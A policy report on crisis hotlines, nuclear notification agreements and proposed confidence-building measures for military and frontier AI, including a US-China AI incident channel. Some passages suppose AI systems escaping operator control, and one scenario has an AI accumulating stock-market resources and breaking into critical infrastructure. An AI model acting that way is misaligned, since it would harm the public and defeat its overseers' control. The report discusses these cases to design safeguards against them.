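Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan for six days. Washington supported Israel, Moscow supported the Arab states, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. They exchanged twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. This was close to an ideal use of a hotline, because Soviet forces could see the aircraft taking off but not why, and Johnson could explain within minutes or hours.

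Two days later, with Israel still advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the link to complain that Johnson's assurances about a ceasefire did not match events. He then warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, Soviet action "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed, at least partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

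Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at a critical moment, but Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the same messages may have helped prevent a clash between the superpowers. Both readings are possible. Kosygin's threat raised the tension, but Johnson also learned from it how seriously Moscow took the Israeli advance, which he might otherwise have underestimated. A link that lets leaders explain themselves will probably also let them threaten each other.

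Later leaders also used the link to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message to Moscow that he later said was meant "to keep up the pressure". President Carter claimed that his message about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest of his presidency. Neither message matched the American proposal of 1962, which had suggested reserving the link for emergencies such as a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary consultation.

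Fast, direct communication can also cause problems. Miller cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon on the 1967 war, in which leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages arrived before reports of the meeting. A direct link between leaders also bypasses most of the officials who might catch a mistake. A government that wants to back down quietly may prefer some ambiguity to a prompt request for its exact intentions.

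### How good is the evidence?

The evidence that hotlines prevent wars is weak. Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a complete list of the times they used their hotline, so historians rely on declassified messages, memoirs and press reports. The 1967 messages are unusually well documented because the US government has released them. But even a full record would not show what would have happened without the hotline. In 1967 both superpowers had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other, and they could have sent the same messages more slowly through their embassies. Better relations may also lead governments both to set up hotlines and to settle crises peacefully, in which case hotlines and peaceful outcomes would occur together even if hotlines did nothing.

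Some dangerous episodes passed without any known use of a hotline. Washington and Moscow did not use theirs in the tense weeks before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. There is also no known hotline message about Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that reportedly alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it was cover for a real attack. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and reportedly did not use the hotline between the two countries to explain. These cases suggest that governments with a hotline won't always think to use it and can sometimes avoid war without it, though they don't prove that hotlines are useless.

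Strategists have also hoped that a hotline could keep a war limited or help to end one. Thomas Schelling, who did much to promote the idea, argued that enemies cannot easily agree on limits or on when to stop unless they can talk. This has never been tested in a nuclear war. Ball concluded in 1991 that the Washington-Moscow link would probably not survive a major nuclear exchange, so it might fail when the two sides had most to gain from talking.

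Miller still considers hotlines worth having as a kind of insurance, and Ball thought the cost of a better one was trivial compared with its possible value in a nuclear war. This seems right, but the argument rests mostly on their low cost, and the historical record supports it only modestly.

### From a link to a duty to notify

The 1963 agreement obliged both governments to keep the link working, but not to tell each other anything. They took that step in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971, which they negotiated alongside the first talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each government must notify the other in three situations:

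- immediately, if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war
- immediately, if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone seems to be interfering with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war
- in advance, if it plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction

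If the incident involves a nuclear weapon, its owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side need only try to avoid being misinterpreted, and may offer or request information. The two governments agreed to use the hotline as their main channel for anything urgent.

The second duty is the most demanding. If an American radar picks up objects that nobody can identify, the United States is supposed to tell Moscow, even though Moscow may have caused the alarm and the message would reveal something about what American radars can and cannot recognise. The agreement leaves the government with the information to judge whether the event could create a risk of war, so a nervous government could easily persuade itself that it need not report yet.

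The duty to announce launches is easier to enforce because the other side can usually see a large missile take off and will know if it received no notice. The 1971 duty and a similar one in the 1972 naval agreement applied only to some launches. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) closed most of the gaps by requiring notice when intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles in general are launched.

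### A permanent office for routine messages

By then the two governments had offices to receive the notices. In the early 1980s the negotiation scholar William Ury and others had proposed a joint American-Soviet centre for controlling crises. In Congress, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, the former Navy Secretary, took up the idea of risk reduction centres. In September 1987 the governments agreed on a less ambitious version, with two national offices called the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each government controlled its own office, and a dedicated link connected the two.

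The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres opened on 1 April 1988. The American one is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to the U.S. State Department's account of the 1987 agreement, they were not meant to manage crises or replace the hotline, which remained for heads of government. At first they exchanged notices of missile launches. Later agreements added messages about inspections, major strategic exercises and nuclear tests. Either side can also send extra information as a goodwill gesture, and representatives of the two centres are supposed to meet at least once a year.

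Routine traffic solves several problems before a crisis. The staff know the format and have a good idea whom they are writing to, and they find out quickly if the equipment breaks. An unusual message is also less likely to cause alarm if the same office receives ordinary ones all the time, whereas any use of a leaders' hotline implies that something is badly wrong.

The launch notices have outlasted much of the arms control around them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals. A month later, Moscow promised to keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov would not say whether they would include every test that New START had covered, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. The treaty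 expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to DW.

That August, the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least a day's notice of ballistic missile and space launches. *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes an angry reply from the Russian Foreign Ministry, which nevertheless said that Russia was still exchanging such notices with the United States. The ministry is not a neutral source, but it would gain little from a claim that Washington could immediately deny.

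These notices probably survived because they benefit the sender at least as much as the recipient. A country that tests a missile does not want its rival to mistake the test for an attack. Officials can also send a standard notice without asking a leader whether to contact the rival at that time.

Lower-level military links show the same advantage. While American and Russian aircraft were bombing targets in Syria, the two militaries' air operations centres had a line for keeping the aircraft apart. Miller cites press reports from 2017 that the centres used it as many as ten or twelve times a day, when relations between the two governments were poor.

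### Four crises in which Beijing did not answer

In March 1971, as Nixon prepared his opening to China, an American official suggested offering Beijing a hotline, which he or she thought the Chinese could easily accept without attaching political conditions. The leaders' link, often called the Beijing-Washington hotline, was set up 27 years later, in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008.

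The defence link is slow even when both sides want to talk. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that a caller has to give 48 hours' notice, which is a third of the length of the 1967 Six-Day War. The link suits planned conversations between ministers, but it is nearly useless for finding out why two aircraft have just collided.

Politics has caused longer delays. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had hit the building by mistake. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin until 14 May. Calls also went unanswered in April 2001, after the collision near Hainan. Richard Armitage, then US Deputy Secretary of State, said it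 was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to pick up the phone when very difficult issues arose.

When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing responded by cancelling several sets of military talks. It did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but Karson and Koh judge that the cancellations made it unusable. The link went unused again in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but the Chinese side refused.

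### Why Beijing stays silent

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that earlier hotlines to China had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms". At least three explanations are better than the idea that Beijing doesn't care about accidents, and they have different implications for how to design a hotline.

One reason calls to China go unanswered is that the officials near the phone cannot speak for the country. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The defence minister, whom American defence secretaries usually deal with, does not command troops. If the top leaders have not yet agreed on what happened, an official who answers an American call can say almost nothing useful, and a careless remark could end a career, so it is safest not to answer.

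This explanation fits 1999 and 2001 fairly well, because both events were sudden and the leaders needed time to establish the facts and settle on a position. It does not fit 2022, because the press had reported Pelosi's plans weeks before she landed, which gave Beijing plenty of time to decide what to say.

A government may instead refuse a call to show anger. It can hardly do that while talking to the other side's defence secretary, and breaking off contact is much easier than moving troops. In 2022 Beijing publicly announced its cancellations as countermeasures. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. If this is the main reason calls go unanswered, faster equipment won't help, and calls are most likely to fail when relations are worst, which is when a misunderstanding would do the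 most damage.

The third explanation is that China objects to crisis channels themselves. Chinese officials have compared them to seat belts for a speeding driver, who feels safer and drives faster. The United States sends ships and aircraft close to China, and the risk of an accident gives it some reason for caution. A reliable way to contain accidents would make these missions less risky to continue. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then the Chinese defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

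The objection is reasonable in principle, since people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. It also matches Redden and Saunders's account of Chinese behaviour at sea, where the risk of collision serves as leverage. But there is little sign that this leverage works. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China about five weeks after the 2001 collision, although Beijing had not answered its calls. Decades of unreliable crisis communication have not persuaded Washington to leave the area, and China's own crews share the danger.

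The seat belt argument is also much weaker for accidents that neither side can use as leverage. If criminals steal a dangerous AI model, or a system gets out of its operators' control, Beijing gains nothing from keeping the Americans nervous. Karson and Koh therefore argue that China is least likely to demand concessions for joining an AI incident channel if both governments feel roughly equally exposed. They wrote before Washington and Beijing announced such a channel in September 2026. After his summit with President Trump in Beijing earlier that year, Xi said the two countries should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. Karson and Koh note this as a small sign of change, though a statement made after a successful summit is weak evidence that Beijing would answer a call during a crisis.

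### Can a link work if the leader waits?

A hotline may do its job even if a leader does not answer at once, as long as it is working when the leader is ready to talk. Moscow and Washington ignored theirs before the 1967 war and then exchanged twenty messages in less than a week. Jiang took a week to speak to Clinton, but the two governments went on to repair much of the damage. A leader who waits may be finding out what happened, calming colleagues or letting public anger cool. Schelling himself warned about the bad influence of haste in a crisis.

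A telephone call requires two people who are willing to talk at the same time, but staff can read a written message even if their leader refuses to reply. If Washington wrote that a missile launch was a test, or that a damaged aircraft was trying to land, Chinese officers could use the information without making any concession. This is a good argument for sending written notices and for staffing the terminal around the clock, since a notice doesn't help if nobody is there to read it.

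A hotline call that is answered days late does not help much if the danger lies in the first few hours. After the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a week's delay was tolerable because neither side was about to attack the other. It would have been far worse if Chinese commanders had thought the bombing was the start of a wider war. Delay is a bigger problem with cyberattacks, because they can spread in minutes and the victim often cannot tell who is responsible.

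### Hotlines for cyber incidents

The closest existing model for digital incidents is a set of three channels that Presidents Obama and Putin announced in June 2013, each for a different level of seriousness. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry questions and notices about incidents that worried either government. If an incident became a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak directly to a senior official of the Russian Security Council. Using the nuclear centers was sensible because they already had trained staff and a secure link. Miller also lists a US-China cyber hotline from 2016.

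The best-known use of the Russian arrangements came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Russian intelligence had stolen emails from Democratic Party officials, and WikiLeaks had been publishing them for months. The Obama administration used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow against further interference. The message went through, so the channel had at least survived the break in relations over Crimea in 2014.

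It is much harder to say whether the warning had any effect. Obama had already told Putin in person in September to "cut it out". He later said that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after that conversation, but most of the stolen emails were already in WikiLeaks' hands. Even if Russia held back in the final week, the reason could equally have been the September conversation, fear of sanctions or a lack of further plans. Russia was also interfering on purpose, so there was no misunderstanding for the channel to clear up. The Americans used it to deliver a threat, much as Kosygin had used the hotline in 1967.

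Larger groups of states have built simpler systems. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. It adopted eleven voluntary cyber security measures in December 2013 and five more in 2016. Members agreed to name contact points, share information about threats and consult each other if an incident might cause political or military tension. The OSCE tests whether the contact points respond.

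The United Nations opened a similar directory to all its members in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than a hundred states have joined. UN staff send the contacts a test message about every six months. Many governments did not know whom to call in another country about a cyberattack, so even an accurate list of names is an improvement. The tests also help catch the most common failure, an entry that nobody updated after an official changed jobs.

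A reply to a scheduled test shows that someone reads the messages. It is weaker evidence of how that person would respond during a real attack, when they may need permission from several ministries to confirm even basic facts. The hourly tests between Washington and Moscow in 1963 had the same limit, but the translators were sending text to staff whose job was to deliver it promptly to the head of government. A contact in a directory of more than a hundred states may be several levels below anyone who can decide what to say.

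## Which confidence-building measures have been proposed for AI?

Researchers began to propose confidence-building measures for AI in detail around 2020. The early proposals were for military systems such as uncrewed ships and aircraft and borrowed heavily from Cold War measures. Since 2023, more proposals have dealt with frontier models built by private companies. Governments have adopted very few of these measures. The best known, a US-led declaration on military AI, has sixty endorsers, not including China or Russia.

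### From military drones to frontier models

Much of this literature goes back to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that Cold War arrangements for sharing information could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. Two follow-ups appeared on 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office: Horowitz and Kahn's *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021) and the CNAS paper on AI and international stability. Horowitz wrote the CNAS paper with Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Their paper lists many measures for military systems and gives the drawbacks of each.

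CNAS cites a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. He used the 1972 naval agreement as his example.

The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Shoker and colleagues left cyber risks out of the proceedings because they thought the subject needed its own forum. That was reasonable at the time, but it leaves a large gap now that hacking is one of the main things governments fear from frontier models.

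The following year, delegates at the workshop that Puscas held for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research scored ten suggested measures, most of them in two versions, for expected impact and political acceptability. The most acceptable was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, which scored 3.7 out of 4 for acceptability but only 3.3 for impact. Agreeing on principles for especially risky uses of AI had the highest impact score, 3.6, and scored 3.2 for acceptability. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Puscas suggests that some states may have been wary of the code because they want a binding treaty on such weapons and saw it as undercutting their position. The differences are small, but states may prefer the measures that require the least of them.

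Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) again proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, perhaps building on the existing US-China maritime talks. Other recent proposals are mostly about frontier models. Karson and Koh want a channel for AI incidents, and MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to compare testing methods regularly.

### The OpenAI-Berkeley list

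In the workshop's list, a system card is a document that describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, and red teaming means deliberately trying to get a model to do something harmful or unexpected. The proceedings say in general terms that either companies or governments could implement the measures, so the last column shows who would probably have to do most of the work.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Who would carry it out |
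|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A rival cannot tell whether a person or an AI system caused a dangerous act | States |
| Incident sharing | Developers and governments repeat failures that others have already seen | Both |
| System cards and transparency reports | Outsiders misjudge what a model can do and where it fails | Both |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Leaders or the public mistake a fake recording for a real one | Both |
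| Collaborative red teaming | Dangerous capabilities go unnoticed until someone uses them | Both |
| Table-top exercises | Officials face a new kind of crisis without knowing how the other side would respond | Mostly states |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Some models give out dangerous information that other models would refuse to give | Mostly companies |

Companies were already doing several of these things for their customers, but it is less clear that the same practices would reassure a rival government. A system card often describes the base model before safety training, and outsiders can rarely access that version to check the description. Shoker and colleagues point out that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A card for a military system might still be useful after an accident, because it would give other states some idea of how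 the system normally behaves and how much its operators tend to rely on it.

Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify content as AI-generated, have a similar weakness. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Whoever makes such a video has no reason to watermark it, and compressing an image can remove some watermarks. A more promising idea in the proceedings is that states could commit, even unilaterally, to using provenance tools in their own diplomatic and security work. If a government always attached a verifiable record of origin to its leader's statements, others would have good reason to doubt a video without one, whether or not forgers cooperated.

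The participants also struggled to say why states would join. They suggested letting states that accept monitoring use shared data and testing facilities, but acknowledged that data might not tempt the United States and China, which already have plenty.

### Proposals for autonomous military systems

The most developed military proposal is what CNAS calls an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for encounters at sea and in the air. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near another state's forces. States would also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a way to ask each other questions, possibly including a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but CNAS thinks the parties would need to write it down so everyone knew what to expect.

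Its main attraction is that countries can check compliance without inspecting any software. A foreign navy can see whether an uncrewed vessel kept its distance, even if it can't read the code that steers the vessel. There is no similarly easy way to verify arms control for autonomous weapons.

CNAS also draws on prize law, the rules that European states developed from the twelfth century onwards for capturing ships in wartime. Warships and privateers often could not receive new orders at sea, so the law set out in advance which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. An autonomous vehicle that has lost radio contact cannot receive new orders either. But prize law broke down in the First World War, because a submarine that surfaced to follow the rules became an easy target. CNAS concludes that the best rules are those that states would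 harm themselves by breaking.

A state could also announce on its own that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired on first. If every navy adopted this policy and every system worked correctly, no vessel would shoot first. But if one vessel mistook a flare for gunfire, it would shoot and the other would return fire, with both following their declared policies.

**Marking.** Militaries could use paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show that a system is autonomous. They already signal in comparable ways, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Unlike visible missiles, however, a marking doesn't prove what it signals. A navy might mark a crewed ship as autonomous to discourage others from approaching, or leave an autonomous one unmarked. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a vessel may switch between modes during a voyage. CNAS warns that a signal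 that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. A simple marking that meant only "nobody is aboard" would avoid some of this confusion, but it wouldn't show who was making the decisions.

**Closed areas.** States could agree to keep autonomous systems out of places where an unexpected encounter would be especially dangerous, such as a demilitarised zone or an airline route. CNAS also mentions overlapping territorial claims and other countries' exclusive economic zones. A ban would help most in these places, but states are least likely to accept one there because staying out could look like giving up a claim. China would probably welcome a ban on American drones in its economic zone, and the United States would refuse it for the same reasons it refuses to stop crewed surveillance there. CNAS expects closed areas to work best where the parties already agree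 that a region is in dispute and have ways of keeping their forces apart.

**Published testing and review policies.** A military could describe how it tests AI systems before fielding them without revealing what the systems can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other states to conduct them without publishing its own. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state could reveal even less, by naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability or defining which capabilities need extra approval. But good advice on testing may help a rival build weapons that work better. It is unclear whether a country should prefer its enemy's weapons to be reliable or unreliable, and CNAS does not try to settle the question in general.

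CNAS also proposes a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. The American and Chinese presidents each affirmed the first in 2024. CNAS calls both confidence-building measures, but the ban is closer to arms control because it would oblige states to forgo a kind of weapon.

### When two uncrewed vessels meet

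Suppose one navy sends an uncrewed vessel to survey the seabed near an island that a rival claims, and the rival sends its own uncrewed vessel to follow it. Both vessels have only intermittent contact with their bases. Many rules in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would still work here, even though they were written for captains.

The rules on manoeuvring carry over most easily to autonomous vessels. Engineers can program a vessel to keep clear of other ships, avoid formations and shadow only from a safe distance, and there is no crew to show off or get tired. But the 1972 agreement leaves distances to the judgement of captains. Without captains to rely on, navies would probably want a specified distance, which would reopen the old argument over minimum distances and surveillance. Today's models might well be able to apply a vague standard such as "a safe distance", but neither navy would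 know in advance how the other's vessel would apply it.

The two vessels could still signal each other if they used a common machine-readable format. The duties of people on shore would hardly change. Officers could still give notice of dangerous activities several days ahead, send complaints through naval attachés and meet every year to review incidents. They might have better evidence, since both vessels would record their movements. However, each navy might be reluctant to hand over recordings that show how well its sensors work.

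The ban on simulated attacks would need rewriting for uncrewed vessels. In 1972 a simulated attack typically meant aiming guns at a ship whose crew could see them and might fire back. An uncrewed vessel may have no visible guns, and what counts as a threat depends on how the other vessel's software classifies it. The navies would therefore have to list specific acts, such as approaching head-on at high speed or switching on a targeting radar. For a vessel without a bridge, a ban on dazzling cameras or jamming navigation would serve the same purpose as the rule against shining lights at a ship's bridge.

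The bigger problem arises when an uncrewed vessel breaks a rule. If a rival's vessel comes within fifty metres, it has no captain who can be warned by radio or whose own life is at risk in a collision. There is also nobody on board to discipline afterwards, whereas in the 1980s a Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot. An agreement could instead require each navy to name a duty officer who answers for a vessel at any hour. Even after losing contact with the vessel, that officer could at least explain what it was supposed to do.

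Software may be easier to correct than people in one respect, because a software change can correct every vessel of the same type, while punishing a pilot changes the behaviour of that pilot and perhaps a few colleagues. The other navy would not see the software change, so it would have to judge from later encounters whether the problem had gone away.

A collision with an uncrewed vessel is less likely to kill anyone and so less likely to start a war, but for the same reason a navy may be more willing to ram or seize one. CNAS notes that drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. An agreement for uncrewed vessels might therefore need rules on seizing and returning them, which prize law had for ships but the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not.

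Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, when states have the most reason to tell each other that something was an accident. He also writes that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". This claim is more modest than the 2021 paper's reference to the agreement's "perceived success", and it seems about right because the agreement's effect is hard to separate from that of other causes.

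### Why software is harder than ships

Photographs can show a rival how many guns a warship has, but not the instructions that decide when an autonomous vessel fires. Lawfare points out that it is easier to lie about a technology that leaves little evidence of its owner's plans for it. Even after a weapon has been used, outsiders may not be able to tell how autonomous it was. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon that had been used in combat, and specialists have disputed the description ever since.

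The side that operates the system may also be unsure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the plane as military and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. If Iran had asked within the hour whether a person or a machine had made the mistake, the United States could not have given a good answer. Even an honest answer may not convince the other side, because a software bug is an easy excuse and hard to verify.

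Private companies own many of the most capable models, which adds another difficulty. The workshop's participants worried that diplomats might not know what capabilities existed in their own countries. A government that lacks this knowledge can hardly reassure a rival, and its promises about a model may depend on a company that never agreed to them.

Software updates make descriptions of AI systems outdated. A navy that tells its rival in January how a patrol vessel behaves may install new software in March. Developers also often discover what a new model can do only by testing it after training, so they may not be able to fully describe an update's effects. Rules about visible behaviour are least affected by updates, since a vessel has to keep its distance whatever software version it is running. Markings, system cards and published test results are more likely to become outdated. States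 could promise to announce major updates, but few militaries would want to tell a rival each time their weapons improved.

### What governments have adopted

The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Forty-five other countries joined it that November, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. China, Russia and North Korea were not among them, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, when they held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Horowitz puts the number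 at sixty in 2026.

The declaration contains ten measures and is not legally binding. According to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command and minimise unintended bias and accidents. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, counts the declaration as an existing confidence-building measure, but it fits the definition only loosely. The endorsing states promise to run their own forces responsibly, which may reassure others, but they do not promise to notify anyone of an accident or answer questions about one. Because China and Russia have not joined, the declaration mainly builds confidence among countries that were already unlikely to fight each other. It could become useful between rivals if its working groups produce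 testing practices that outsiders copy.

Support at the United Nations is much wider. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. 163 states have backed a narrower General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Both resolutions are non-binding, and neither sets up a hotline or requires states to report incidents.

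More detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group has had confidence-building measures on its timetable since March 2023. Puscas finds that states on opposite sides of the treaty debate support these measures, but for different reasons. Many of those that want a treaty insist that the measures must not replace it. Turkey wanted to give them priority as part of a step-by-step approach. Britain argued that a treaty could not serve the same purpose, and that states would still need the measures if they agreed on one.

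In November 2026 the convention's review conference could have started treaty negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or legal status. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group could use that time to write rules for encounters between autonomous systems, but any member can block them.

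## How would one government notify another of an AI incident?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Notifying another government through such a channel takes several steps, and if any of them fails, that government has to guess what happened. Staff at an AI company have to notice that something has gone wrong and tell their own government. Officials there have to decide whether it is serious enough to tell a rival. The message then has to reach someone on the other side who understands it and can act on it.

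Much of the detailed design work comes from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Two of its researchers, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, previewed the institute's recommendations after the Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, described a standing dialogue that would include notification procedures. After the two governments agreed on a channel, IAPS issued a memo on how to start it quickly. The memo recommends a standard text template, describes whom each side should notify and gives examples of events that should prompt a message.

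### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing goes on all the time, in every direction, and mostly before anything has gone wrong. For example, a company that finds a new way to trick models into giving dangerous answers might warn its competitors. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, and usually goes one way, from a company to a public authority. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage, and the developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of it.

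A notice between governments is most like an incident report, but Elmgren and Koh avoid the word "reporting" because it suggests a legal duty, and their channel would be voluntary.

Mixing up these activities can do harm. The forum warns that companies will say less in informal technical conversations if those conversations can trigger a formal duty to report, and the same is probably true of government experts. Officials may also assume that someone is dealing with an incident because a report has arrived. The forum also wants narrow definitions and deadlines that leave time for analysis. This advice suits its members, who would have to file the reports, but it is also sensible for a channel between rival governments, since a government that receives hundreds of trivial notices could easily miss an important one.

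### The 2024 and 2026 proposals

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Ruhl gives two scenarios. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants Chinese forces to know that the drone's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington may have only minutes to work together.

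| | Ruhl, 2024 | Elmgren and Koh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian and military systems | Shared risks such as malfunction, loss of control and theft by third parties |
| What prompts a message | Incidents, and possibly major training runs and new military deployments | Urgent incidents, with routine exchanges to keep the channel working |
| Link | A new hotline or an existing one | A dedicated channel |
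| Who talks | National leaders in the gravest cases | Diplomats and technical officials from civilian agencies |
| Commitment | An agreement with duties to notify | Voluntary, but formally recognised and renewable |

Advance notice of training runs would give a rival more warning than notice of accidents, but it would also reveal how fast the sender's capabilities were growing. When Ruhl wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell their government about the largest runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Elmgren and Koh leave such notices out and want a channel that gives neither side an advantage. Their proposal is less ambitious but probably easier to agree on.

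They prefer civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The record of the Defense Telephone Link mostly supports this, although Ruhl cites one apparent success. In 2020 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the link to assure a Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. A purely civilian channel would be less suited to military incidents, such as the one in Ruhl's first scenario, which involves a drone belonging to the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence links and the maritime talks for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, and use the new dialogue for other incidents.

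### Which events would count?

The usual definitions of an AI incident are far too broad for notification between governments. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an incident as an event in which someone suffers harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. One of its examples is an American chatbot that gave bad eating advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. This was a serious failure, but the United States had no need to notify China of it urgently.

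Elmgren and Koh set a much higher threshold. An incident must be a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and it must endanger people or property enough to require a large emergency effort. They exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance, and would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. The American proposal before the September agreement was vaguer. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), it covered AI incidents that could threaten national security.

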